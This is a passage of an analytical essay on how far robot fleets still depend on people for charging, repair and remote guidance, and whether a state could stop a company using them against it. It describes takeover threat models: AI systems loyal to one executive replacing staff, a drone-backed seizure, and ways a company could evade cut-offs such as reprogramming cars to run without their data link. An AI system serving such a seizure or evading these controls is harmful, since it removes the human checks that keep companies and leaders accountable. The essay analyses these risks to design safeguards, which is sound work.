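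Atlas and the Walker S2 are at an earlier stage. Hyundai and Boston Dynamics were still training Atlas at a Georgia car plant in October 2026, according to The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026). MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says UBTech's partnerships with big technology companies have so far been pilots and concept tests. Airbus, which agreed this year to buy Walker S2s for aircraft assembly, calls its project early concept testing.

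UBTech's newest model, the Walker S3, runs for up to eight hours. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) reports that the robot's batteries can be replaced without shutting it down. This could mean that the robot swaps them itself or that a worker does it.

Some humanoids can recharge without swapping batteries. The Figure 03 stands on a pad and charges through coils in its feet. At 2 kilowatts, its 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery takes at least 70 minutes to fill, so it works less of the day than a robot that swaps batteries, but the pad has no moving parts that could jam.

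### Charging a car without hands

Small robots can recharge themselves more easily than robotaxis can. Warehouse robots routinely drive onto their chargers, and many inspection and police drones land in a weatherproof box that recharges them through metal contacts. A robotaxi needs a thick cable pushed firmly into a socket.

Tesla's robotaxis can drive into a charging station, but staff still plugged them in as of October 2026, according to IT之家's *特斯拉拟用Optimus为Robotaxi充电，终极目标无线充电* (2026). A video from Austin shows employees plugging in both the Model Y and the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi. When a car parks too far from the charger, employees move the car. Two Tesla managers said they hoped Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, would soon take over the plugging. They see this as a stopgap until wireless charging is ready.

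RoboDock, a three-person company in San Francisco, is building a robot for the same job. It uses cameras to find the charging port, plugs in the cable and inspects the car after each trip. It fits into existing depots without changes to the layout. YesPress' *RoboDock and the Last Manual Job in a Driverless World* (2026), a promotional profile, reports the company's claim that plugging in by hand costs about $900,000 a year per depot. That looks high for the work alone. The 480-car depot in the earlier example needs 32 hours of plugging and unplugging a day, which costs about $340,000 a year at the $29 an hour that Transdev pays. RoboDock's figure might include overheads, waiting time, inspections or a bigger depot.

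If a robot could match a worker's four minutes per car, two robots could serve all 480 cars in a day, though a depot would want a few more for busy periods. A company could then stop depending on people for this job by buying a few robots, once they worked reliably. RoboDock's claims don't yet show that the robots are reliable.

With wireless charging, the car parks over a pad and a coil in the pad passes energy to a coil under the car, so no cable has to be plugged in. The US communications regulator approved Tesla's system earlier in 2026. Wireless systems have so far been slow. Porsche's wireless charger for the electric Cayenne delivers 11 kilowatts, and an empty Jaguar I-PACE would need nearly eight hours to charge at that rate. A depot would need at least 182 pads of that power to keep 480 cars charged, compared with 40 fast chargers.

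Pads would also tie a fleet more closely to its depots, because a car that could charge only on a pad could not use an ordinary public station if officials closed its depot. The Cybercab avoids this problem because it also has a charging socket. But IT之家 reports that it can't charge from alternating current, the kind household sockets supply, so for now it depends on Tesla's fast chargers.

### Cleaning, diagnosis and recovery

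Wipers and sprays already clean the sensors on some self-driving cars during a trip, and automatic car washes have existed for decades. Cabins are harder to clean because passengers leave different kinds of mess in awkward places. When Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in 2024, it showed a video of a robotic arm vacuuming and wiping the car's cabin, but this demonstration isn't evidence of daily use. A fleet that carries no passengers could skip cabin cleaning.

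Diagnosis is further along than repair. Cars and robots detect many of their own faults, and Hertz uses camera arches at some American airports to find damage on rental cars. Software can also restart a computer without anyone touching it. In the 96-robot fleet described earlier, most faults began with a computer or the network, so software might clear many of those. Someone would still have to replace or adjust parts to fix the hardware faults, even when the robot had diagnosed them correctly.

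A fallen humanoid robot may be able to get up by itself if it is still in working order. In 2025 researchers at the University of Illinois trained a Unitree G1 to get up from its back or front, including on grass, snow and slopes. For a driverless car with a flat battery or a broken wheel, companies still send a person with a tow truck, because somebody has to attach the car even if software can drive the truck.

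### Replacing broken parts

According to *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017), a self-repairing robot needs the ability to change its own body and a supply of new parts. Commercial robots' bodies have become easier to change, but the robots can't yet do it themselves. Boston Dynamics says a customer can replace any of Atlas's limbs on site in under five minutes, but it expects people to do the work and plans to train and certify its customers' maintenance teams.

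Suppose Atlas learned to replace another robot's limb, and each robot in a fleet of 1,000 broke down once every 30 days because of one bad limb. The fleet would use about 33 limbs a day, so a stock of 1,000 suitable limbs would last a month. After that, the robots could take good limbs from broken machines. If the faults were spread evenly over both arms and both legs, every four breakdowns would cost the fleet only one robot, and it would take 83 days to lose half its robots, compared with 21 days without repairs. A shortage of parts would still stop the fleet, but more slowly than a shortage of mechanics would have.

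Researchers at Columbia University have built very simple robots that take parts from each other. Their paper, *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues 2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), requires that a robot grow or repair itself without help from outside machinery, except robots made of the same components, and that it receive only energy and more of those components.

Each component is a battery-powered bar with a magnet at each end. It weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. Six bars can form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, which moves by toppling over. Adding a seventh bar as a walking stick makes it about two-thirds faster down a slope.

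In the repair experiment, the robot's walking stick had to be replaced as if its battery had died:

1. The tetrahedron crawled to a spare bar and attached itself.
2. The dead bar pulled in its magnets, dropped off and rolled away down the slope.
3. The tetrahedron toppled twice to get into position.
4. A little over three minutes after the start, it picked up the spare, and it later walked on with it.

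A person steered the robots with a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a prepared sequence of movements. So the tests show that the robots are physically able to make the repair, but not that they can decide what to do. The robot also needed the slope to pick up the spare.

Wyder and colleagues also tested whether a finished robot could help others assemble. It reached through a slot in a platform, lifted a flat arrangement of bars and held it while the bars joined into a tetrahedron. The team tried various set-ups over 61 trials, and three of the ten attempts with the final one succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Common causes of failure were operator mistakes, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections. Low batteries and lost connections are also familiar weaknesses of much larger fleets.

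Wyder and colleagues call their results nascent. They argue that robots built from a few simple modules will repair themselves more easily than humanoids. They also argue that human engineers probably won't be able to maintain the growing number of robots in the long run. Each of their modules costs more than $200 in materials and is far too weak for factory work. A robotaxi has thousands of different parts, and most were not designed for another robot to remove.

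### Can AI replace the remote assistants?

Software in the car has already taken over much of the remote agents' work. Waymo's software usually solves a problem before the remote agent does, and Motional's cars now rarely make one once-common request because they drive better. But all seven companies that replied to Senator Markey still used remote agents, and progress is hard to measure because Waymo refused to disclose how often its cars request help.

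A company could also have an AI system in the control centre answer the remaining requests. The system would have a bigger computer than the car's and reports from the rest of the fleet. It would also remove the queue. In the earlier example, 3,000 cars making three requests an hour each would create enough work for 75 people and overwhelm 70 agents. The company could instead run 75 copies of the AI, or several hundred, and shut most of them down an hour later.

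Copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. When a human agent gave a Waymo car wrong information about a school bus, the error affected that car. An AI assistant that made the same error might repeat it for every car that requested help with a school bus. A company could reduce the risk by having a second, different system check the answers, but it would have to test whether the two fail on different problems.

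Where the AI assistant runs affects how easily someone can stop the fleet. A central assistant needs a data link, just as a human one does, so a car that loses its connection also loses the advice. If the company can run an equally capable assistant on the car's own computer, the car will still have guidance when remote staff walk out or someone blocks its SIM card.

### Closure

Closure is the share of the parts, energy and work needed to sustain a robot system that the system itself supplies. A system with high closure can still fail quickly if it cannot do a repair that is needed often. Suppose a fleet of humanoids needs 20 kinds of repair and the robots learn to do 19 of them, which gives a closure of 95 percent. If the missing repair is replacing a knee motor that fails after 30 days on average, half the robots will have a bad knee within 21 days without human mechanics. If it is replacing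 a casing that cracks once in three years, closure is the same, but half the fleet will still be working after two years.

It is more useful to count breakdowns than kinds of repair. If a robot breaks down once every M days on average, and the robots can repair a share c of those breakdowns, the fleet's endurance without mechanics is

0.69 × M ÷ (1 − c).

If each robot breaks down every 30 days on average, half the fleet will be out of service after 21 days without self-repair, 42 days if the robots repair half of all breakdowns, about 14 months if they repair 95 percent, and nearly six years if they repair 99 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes when the robots learn the last few common repairs. These figures assume that spare parts don't run out and that the robots doing repairs are as easy to repair as the rest.

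Measuring closure by weight is even less informative. The Walker S3 weighs 59 kilograms, and its chips probably account for less than 1 percent of that. A factory that could make everything except the chips would then have over 99 percent closure by weight but could not finish a robot.

### Robots that build robots

The survey calls self-reproduction the ultimate form of self-repair. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. His design has a constructor, which can build any machine from a written description, and a copier, which duplicates the description. Given a description of the whole system, the constructor builds a second system and the copier gives it a copy of the description. Von Neumann assumed that the machine had all the parts it needed.

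In a 1980 NASA summer study, engineers sketched a 100-tonne factory that would land on the Moon, mine the soil and build a copy of itself in about a year. They thought it could supply 90 to 96 percent of its own material. The rest would come from Earth as what they called vitamin parts, such as microchips and precision bearings, which weigh little but are hard to make.

Each new factory would need 4 to 10 tonnes of imports from Earth, so the total would grow with the colony. Five rounds of doubling would add 31 factories and require 124 to 310 tonnes. Stopping the shipments would stop the growth, although existing factories could keep running until their imported parts wore out.

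More recently, Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that with today's physical technology, and with AI doing all the thinking, robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. At that rate, 1,000 robots would become a million in ten years. They estimate how fast the growth could go once it started, not when it would start. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, such growth is under way by 2029, but they offer it as a warning rather than a forecast.

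Humanoids have begun to appear in the factories that such growth would need. Figure said in 2025 that its humanoids would help build humanoids at a plant designed to make up to 12,000 a year. Boston Dynamics says Hyundai plans a factory that can make thousands of robots a year. Texas Instruments has bought UBTech's Walker S2 humanoids for its chip plants, and UBTech uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. MERICS sees this as a possible two-way supply chain.

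All of these companies still rely on human staff and thousands of outside suppliers. A humanoid that carries boxes through a chip plant does a tiny part of the work of making a chip, and the plant's purest chemicals and most precise machines come from a few specialised firms. Robots may therefore do most of the work in a factory long before they can produce the parts and materials it needs. Until then, losing one foreign supplier could still stop production.

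### How long the fleet lasts without people

This hypothetical case combines the earlier estimates for energy, repair and guidance. A fleet of 1,000 busy robotaxis loses all its depot workers, mechanics and remote staff at once, but the electricity stays on. Each car breaks down once every 30 days and hits a problem its software can't solve once every 100 hours of driving. The company then automates one job after another.

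| Stage | Charging | Repair | Guidance | Fleet lasts at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing automated | 7 hours | 21 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Robots make 95% of repairs | 7 hours | 14 months | 3 days | 7 hours |
| They also plug in the cars and clean the sensors | No limit | 14 months | 3 days | 3 days |
| AI also solves 90% of the remaining driving problems | No limit | 14 months | 29 days | 29 days |
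| The electricity then fails | 7 hours | 14 months | 29 days | 7 hours |

Getting robots to do almost all repairs is by far the hardest step, but it wouldn't keep the fleet running any longer, because the cars' batteries would still be flat after seven hours. Plugging in a charging cable is a much simpler skill, and it would let the fleet run ten times as long. After that, the fleet would be limited by its need for guidance, and better repairs still wouldn't help.

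The order depends on the assumptions. If the software is worse, and every 10 hours each car meets a problem it can't solve, guidance also runs out after about seven hours. Using robots to plug in the cars would then gain the company almost nothing until the software also improved.

In the fourth stage, the fleet would last closer to 27 days than 29, because some cars would break down while others got stuck. The last line assumes no backup power. A generator would help only while diesel deliveries continued.

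### Who could still refuse?

A company could keep its fleet running through a strike even if the robots can't do all their own upkeep. If 1,000 robots have 33 breakdowns a day and repair 95 percent of them, people have to handle fewer than two a day, which one or two mechanics could manage. Keeping only half the fleet working would take less than one human repair a day. The company may therefore need so few mechanics that it can choose them for their loyalty.

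The Scottish workers who refused to repair Chilean air force engines had an effect because the factory could not quietly hand the job to someone else. A repair robot would have worked on those engines like any others. A company could program its robots to refuse certain jobs, such as mounting weapons, but it could also remove that restriction if it controlled the software. It would still need the consent of its engineers and the managers who give the orders.

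People outside the depot, at power stations, chip plants and parts factories, could also refuse, but most would have less influence over an existing fleet. A mechanic's refusal leaves a particular robot broken that day, while a chip maker's may have no visible effect until the spares run out, perhaps years later. Chip workers also can't easily tell which robot a chip will end up in. Power station workers are the exception, because losing electricity stops a self-maintaining fleet as quickly as any other.

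Humanoid robots may not need a recognisable depot. Boston Dynamics says Atlas's charging system runs on an ordinary 110 or 220 volt supply and needs no rewiring. Any warehouse with electricity, spare batteries and a shelf of parts could serve as a workshop. If robots maintained themselves, there would be none of the daily traffic of cleaners and mechanics that makes a depot easy to spot.

### Rules that keep people involved

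Some governments require companies to keep people in the system whether or not the robots need them. Shanghai's measures for self-driving tests and demonstrations, in force since 30 October 2026, are among the strictest. A company needs one remote safety officer per driverless vehicle, or one for every three with the city's approval, and must send staff to a stranded vehicle within 15 minutes. The measures run until 29 October 2031, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, so they may still apply when cars need far less help than they do now.

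The city's consultation draft had allowed two hours, but the adopted rule allows only 15 minutes. The draft also required remote officers to have at least three years' driving experience and to be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency. It required driverless cars to accept emergency instructions from the traffic police and barred companies from disconnecting the city's data monitoring. The final text may differ on these points too.

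The staffing rule would be expensive for a large fleet. A company with 3,000 cars on the road would need 3,000 officers on duty at the default of one per car, or 1,000 if each officer handled the maximum of three. Keeping 1,000 on duty every hour of the week would take about 4,200 people working 40 hours each. Waymo covers the same number of cars with roughly 300 people.

The rule also gives the officers collective influence that Waymo's agents lack. If half of them refused to work, a company already at the three-car limit would legally have to park half its fleet. At Waymo, more than four-fifths of the agents might have to walk out before half the cars stopped.

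Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong province, has required at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles since September 2026. Germany's rule that a human must supervise each self-driving vehicle has a similar purpose but sets no such ratio.

These rules keep the safety officer's job in law but don't make the car depend on the officer. China's new national standard will make officers less necessary, since it will require cars to drive safely without remote help. A Shanghai robotaxi may soon be legally required to have a safety officer it doesn't need. If the officers walked out, the cars would stop only if the company parked them, or if the cars had been built to require an officer's approval and the company could not remove that requirement.

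## Would control of these supports let a state stop a defiant company?

Cutting off a fleet's supports would probably wear down a company within days if it wanted to keep most of its robots working against a government's orders. But most cut-offs would take effect too late if the company needed the robots for only a few hours, because a robotaxi can drive for 12 hours on one charge and go for weeks without a mechanic. Both conclusions are inferences, since there is no documented case of a company trying either.

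### The reassuring argument

Someone who finds the fleet's dependence reassuring could argue like this:

1. A robot fleet needs sites, electricity, technicians, servers, a data link and remote staff.
2. The state can reach enough of these supports to cut the fleet off.
3. The state would decide to do so in time.
4. Without the supports, the fleet would stop before the company achieved its aim.

Therefore a fleet gives a company little power against the state.

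The argument is weaker than it looks because it needs all four premises to be true. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should think it only 41 percent likely that all four are true. The conclusion could still be right even if a premise is false, because a state also has police, soldiers and control over bank accounts.

### Preparing for a cut-off

A company that expects a cut-off can make its fleet less dependent on outside support by storing diesel and spare parts, copying its software to a data centre abroad, and programming its robots to keep working when they lose their connection.

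Large stocks of fuel and parts are hard to hide. In normal use, 1,000 robotaxis need about 100 megawatt-hours a day. To supply that from diesel generators for a month, a company would need more than 4 megawatts of generating capacity and about 800,000 litres of fuel, enough to fill 25 road tankers. Fuel dealers, fire inspectors and neighbours would notice, and so would parts makers if a customer suddenly ordered a year's supply of sensors. A government that watched for such purchases might get weeks of warning.

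The state would get much less warning if the company planned to keep only part of its fleet running. If the company needed only 100 of the 1,000 cars on the road at any time, it could store a tenth of the fuel and call it a reserve for power cuts. Copying software or changing how the cars respond to lost connections would take only hours, and a visitor to the depot would see nothing unusual.

Many companies also store fuel and parts for innocent reasons. Suppose a country has 200 robot companies and one of them plans to defy the government. Its stocks look suspicious, but so do those of ten others that are worried about storms or shortages. Officials would have good reason to inspect all 11 companies, but a poor case for shutting any of them down.

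### Who gives the order?

As described in earlier sections, a national government can reach most of a domestic fleet's supports. But the many bodies that make up a government may disagree. A mayor, a governor and a president could give an electric utility contradictory orders, and some officials might side with the company. The utility's managers would then have to guess whose orders would still count a week later.

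Military officers have to make a similar guess during a coup. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that they mostly want to be on the winning side and avoid fighting their colleagues. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that a coup is therefore a coordination problem, and plotters try to convince every officer that the others have already joined. If utility managers, phone companies and police chiefs think the same way, each may wait for another to act first.

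Divided authority can also protect a state. Many rulers try to guard against coups by setting up armed forces that answer to them separately from the regular army, a practice called counterbalancing. These forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, according to Hamilton College's summary of Erica De Bruin's research. A company facing several independent authorities would likewise have to win over or disable more than one.

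Whether dividing control among several bodies helps depends on whether each can act alone. Suppose there are five, and each has a 60 percent chance of acting in time. If any one of them can stop the fleet by cutting a support, the chance that it stops is 99 percent. If all five have to agree, the chance is 8 percent. These figures assume that each body decides independently. If they watch each other, as Singh's officers do, the first figure would be lower and the second higher.

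### Why officials might wait

Officials with the power to act may still hesitate. California's regulators took 5 days to restrict Waymo and 22 days to suspend Cruise, and both companies obeyed. A company that meant to resist would use every delay the law allows.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) notes that complex lawsuits against monopolies often take years, and that new laws can too. The head of a powerful company could hide some of its strength in subsidiaries or allies' firms. The company could also lobby, and blocking a political decision is often much easier than pushing one through.

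The state may also need the fleet. If one company's robots deliver a third of a city's groceries, officials who shut it down have to find another way to deliver them. They would want strong evidence before doing that, so a company can make itself harder to shut down by being useful. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The same policy would help with robots, because if three companies each made a third of the deliveries, officials could stop one and ask the other two to run longer hours.

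A state would find it easier to decide to act if a company openly defied it, for example by publicly ignoring a suspension or sending robots into a government building. Most of the reasons to wait concern a company that has broken no law or whose plans are unclear. But by the time a company is openly defiant, the state might have only hours left to respond.

### How long a seizure of power takes

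Even a prompt cut-off fails if the company achieves its aim before the fleet stops. Coups are the best evidence of how long that might take. The average coup takes about 13 hours once it is physically under way, according to *How to Seize a Country*, a Time article about a handbook by the strategist Edward Luttwak.

An average coup lasts only an hour longer than a robotaxi can drive on a full battery. If every car left its depot fully charged and never stopped, the fleet would run out of power an hour before the coup ended. It would not matter whether officials cut off the chargers in the first hour or the tenth, because the cars would not have come back to charge. Cars that spent part of the time parked would last to the end.

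The 13-hour figure is old and rough. Luttwak's handbook dates from 1968, although he revised it in *Coup d'État* (2016). *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists his data as covering 1945 to 1967. Better timings are scarce, partly because, as a review of Singh's book in War on the Rocks points out, scholars have mostly studied the causes and results of coups rather than how they unfold.

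More recent cases were also short. In Benin in 2025, soldiers tried to overthrow President Patrice Talon, but he escaped and loyal forces kept control of key institutions. At his request, Nigeria carried out air strikes on the plotters' positions. The attempt collapsed within hours, according to *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a Council on Foreign Relations guide for American officials responding to a coup abroad. It gives them 12 hours to assess the crisis and up to three days to choose an initial strategy, by which point an average coup in Luttwak's time would have long been over.

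Coups can also succeed with very few people. Time reports that 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah, and that 3,500 from an army of 600,000 were enough in South Korea. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that a loyal tenth of a country's military AI systems could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing in a crisis.

Such a quick victory would be harder for a company than for a general. Powell and Thyne count only attempts by the military or other elites within the state, so a seizure by a private company would not appear in their data. A general can plausibly claim that the army is behind him. Officers who saw a company's robots surrounding a ministry would have less reason to think that their own commanders had agreed to it, and more reason to resist. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups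 Isn’t a Bug* describes civilian support as a common and perhaps critical part of coups, and a company might have trouble finding any.

A company that seized power quickly would also have to keep it. Powell and Thyne call a coup successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters of 1991 removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days, so their coup doesn't count as successful. A company that took a capital in one night would still need to charge its robots over the next week to hold it.

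### When a company no longer needs its staff

People who seize power have so far needed many others to help them use it. On 13 March 1920, soldiers, veterans and right-wing civilians led by Wolfgang Kapp and General Walter von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin. Almost all of the German army supported them or stayed neutral. The elected government fled and called for a general strike, which up to 12 million workers joined.

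Berlin's gas, water and electricity supplies failed. Zunes (2017), in *Civil Resistance Against Coups*, recounts that the banks refused to give the plotters money and that the coup's leaders could not find secretaries to type their memos. Civil servants refused to carry out their orders, and the coup had collapsed by 17 March, according to German History in Documents and Images.

Zunes studied a dozen later cases and concluded that holding government buildings is different from controlling the state. Coup plotters need officials, local governments and ordinary people to cooperate. But refusing to cooperate doesn't always stop them. Large campaigns against coups in Honduras in 2009 and the Maldives in 2012 failed.

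A defiant company would need cooperation from its own staff and then from the people it hoped to rule. Engineers would have to change the robots' software, depot workers would have to charge the robots, and managers would have to pass on the orders. Any of them could refuse or call the police. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that commanders in South Korea probably prevented something worse when they refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. The same article argues that needing large numbers of people has held companies in check, as it has governments.

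Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could remove this check, because a leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Nobody would then be left to refuse an order, and strikes would lose much of their force. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots as capable as soldiers and manual workers.

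A company could keep a secret more easily with a smaller staff. Suppose 50 employees have to know about a plan, and each has a 2 percent chance of warning the authorities. The chance that at least one of them will is 64 percent. If AI does most of the work and only five people have to know, the chance drops to 10 percent.

Forethought's report describes how a company might use its robots to take power. In the scenario, a company's AI systems automate AI research, then most other work, and replace all the company's employees. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones, which attack key officials. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

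The paper describes this path as more plausible than one in which a company secretly builds an army from the start. Most of the growth in the scenario happens in the open. A government looking for suspicious stocks of fuel and parts would find enormous ones, but they would look like the property of a very successful manufacturer. Early warning would fail because the company had done nothing illegal.

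The scenario leaves out where the drones charge and who repairs them. This hardly matters for the initial attack, because each drone needs only one battery charge, but drones on patrol have to recharge repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 small drones have to be in the air at all times, and each flies for 30 minutes and then charges for an hour. The company would need 3,000 drones. If it lost every charger at once, the charge left in their batteries would keep the patrol going for about 45 minutes.

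But officials would have trouble finding those chargers. If each drone draws 150 watts in flight, the whole patrol needs about 165 kilowatts from the grid, less than two of the fast chargers at Uber's planned Houston depot can supply. A generator on a trailer could provide that much power, and one tanker of diesel would last a month. The robots in the scenario could also do the repairs. So the state would have more opportunities to interfere with a patrol than with the attack, but outsiders would control few of this company's supports. The company might still depend on other firms for fuel, chips and raw materials, but it could store them.

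In his interview with AXRP, Davidson says a company planning a coup would find it hard to build hidden loyalties into all of a future army's AI systems, because there would be hundreds of specialised ones in different kinds of equipment. It would be especially hard if military contractors checked the designs. This obstacle protects the state's own robots, but it doesn't apply to a fleet the company designs for itself, because the company doesn't have to hide its control from a customer.

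### Six hours or seven days

Two hypothetical cases show how much the effect of cutting off a support depends on the company's aim. In both, a company has 1,000 fully charged robotaxis, and the state cuts off one support at the start. The table gives the share of cars that would be out of action if the company tried to keep them all driving, using the same assumptions about breakdowns and software as before.

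| What the state cuts off | After 6 hours | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0% | 100% |
| Mechanics | 1% | 21% |
| Sensor suppliers | 0% | under 1% |
| Remote staff, if each car gets stuck once in 100 hours | 6% | about 80% |
| Remote staff, if each car gets stuck once in 10 hours | 45% | nearly 100% |
| Data link, if the software stops disconnected cars | 100% | 100% |

In the shorter case, the company sends its cars at two in the morning to block the roads around a capital's government district. Its humanoid robots enter the ministries and the national broadcaster. The company hopes that officials and officers will have accepted it as the new government by eight o'clock.

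Cutting off the electricity, mechanics or suppliers achieves almost nothing in that time. The humanoids run for about five hours on a charge and might need power by seven, but they could plug into the ministries' own sockets. The cars need hardly any power once parked, and they block a road just as well with an empty battery. Luttwak's handbook suggested a similar tactic, blocking a capital's runways with parked trucks. The state would need tow trucks to clear the roads, and 50 of them, each removing two cars an hour, would take 10 hours.

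The data link is the only support in the table whose loss could reliably stop the cars before eight, and only if the company hadn't changed the software. A company that had planned the seizure would surely have changed it. It might also send robots to the phone companies and the electric utility's control room to stop the state from cutting off data or power. Utility workers could still go to the substations and open the breakers by hand, but that would take time and courage.

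The outcome would therefore depend mainly on whether police and soldiers resisted and whether officials obeyed the company. Capturing the broadcaster would not guarantee success. In Turkey in 2016, the coup plotters took over the state broadcaster, CNN Turk and a major newspaper, and still failed. If the government survived until the next afternoon, the company's robots would be scattered across the city with flat batteries and nowhere safe to charge.

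In the longer case, a regulator suspends the company's permit and the company refuses to stop. It attacks nobody, but wants to stay on the roads for a week to show that the government can't enforce the order. The state blocks the cars' SIM cards, disconnects the depots, and posts police at their gates and at the public charging stations.

The company loses its taxi service almost at once, and its bank can freeze the fares. To keep all the cars driving normally on diesel, it would need almost six tankers of fuel for the week, and police could turn back deliveries of any fuel it had not stored beforehand.

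But the company could keep some cars moving. If it sent out 100 at a time, the charge in the 1,000 batteries would last five days, and less than a third of a tanker of diesel would cover the other two days of the week. With good software, about one car an hour would get stuck, or 168 in the week. So it could still have 100 cars on the streets on the seventh day, even if it lost its electricity, data link and remote staff.

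Police would have to remove the cars. At 10 an hour, officers and tow crews would clear the whole fleet in about four days. In that time, police could also arrest managers, and employees could find out what was happening and leave. A court could order the bank to stop paying anyone who stayed. In this case, cutting off the supports would shrink the fleet enough for ordinary policing to deal with what was left.

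A standoff would be much harder for the state if the robots were armed or if the state needed them for its own work. On the second day, hospitals that relied on the fleet for deliveries might ask the government to give in. The company could offer to resume those deliveries first and present itself as the reasonable side.

### Keeping stop points by law

Robots will need less outside help as they get better at maintaining themselves. A legislature could respond by requiring companies to keep ways for outsiders to halt their fleets. For instance, the law might require each large depot to have its own power switch in the street, or each robot to have an expiring digital permit, like the one described earlier, that outside bodies would renew.

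Such a law could restore the time that a state loses when a company prepares well. A permit that expired after four hours could stop a fleet partway through a six-hour seizure, which no power cut could do. To avoid that, the company would first have to remove the permit check from 1,000 robots, which employees or inspectors might notice. Removing the check would itself be a crime under the law, so officials could act before the company used any robots against them.

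The most serious objection is that the government could abuse this control. Goodall warned that cheap lockdowns might become frequent, and an official who can stop every robot can also stop those carrying people to a protest or supplies to striking workers. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have been quite robust against military coups but less so against leaders who gradually remove the checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela and Hungary. A stop command that only the president controls protects the country from a defiant company, which is a rare or unprecedented danger, but worsens the more familiar danger of a leader escaping those checks. The company may also sometimes be right to refuse an order, for example if a president wants its robots to round up opponents.

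To stop governments from turning their autonomous weapons on opponents at home, Forethought's article suggests requiring more than one party to authorise the weapons' use, confining them to certain areas with software, and limiting how much force any one person can command. Lawmakers could also adapt the idea of shared control to company fleets.

Suppose five bodies, including a court and a committee of the legislature, each renew the robots' permits every few hours, and the robots keep working as long as at least three renewals arrive. A president who controls one or two of the bodies can't stop the fleet. If a company took over the capital and locked up the members of three of these bodies, its own robots would stop within hours.

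The scheme would also be fairly safe from intruders. If attackers have a 5 percent chance each year of knocking out any one body's system, the chance that three or more of the five are out at once is at most about 0.1 percent a year. In a real emergency, if each body has an 80 percent chance of agreeing to stop the fleet in time, three or more would do so in 94 percent of cases.

Those numbers depend on the five bodies being independent, and in the worst cases they would not be. A government that had taken over the courts and the legislature could control all five. A foreign enemy could study the one program all five used and disable every copy on the first day of a war. That would stop the country's delivery robots when it needed them, without the enemy having to attack any depots. Such an attack would do more damage if robots did more of the country's work.

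Ordinary failures would also become worse, because every company's robots would depend on one more connection that could fail. The 24-hour permit in the earlier example would keep robots running through most server failures, but it would be useless against a six-hour seizure. Lawmakers could exempt ambulances and medical deliveries, but a company planning a seizure would then have a reason to register as many of its robots as possible as ambulances.

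The two kinds of stop point carry very different risks. A switch outside a depot adds little to a government's power, because most governments can already order a utility to cut off a customer. It leaves the neighbours' electricity on, a fault affects only one site, and an intruder abroad can't reach it if it only works by hand. But it is slow, and a company with generators can get around it. The expiring permit works faster and is harder to avoid, though a mistake or an attack could stop robots across the whole country.

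The permit is easiest to justify for robots that carry weapons or could overpower people. There are likely to be fewer of them than taxis and delivery robots, a sudden stop would inconvenience fewer people, and a few hours of misuse could do far more damage. For taxis, a depot switch and enough tow trucks may be a better choice, even though a thousand parked taxis can block a capital for most of a day.
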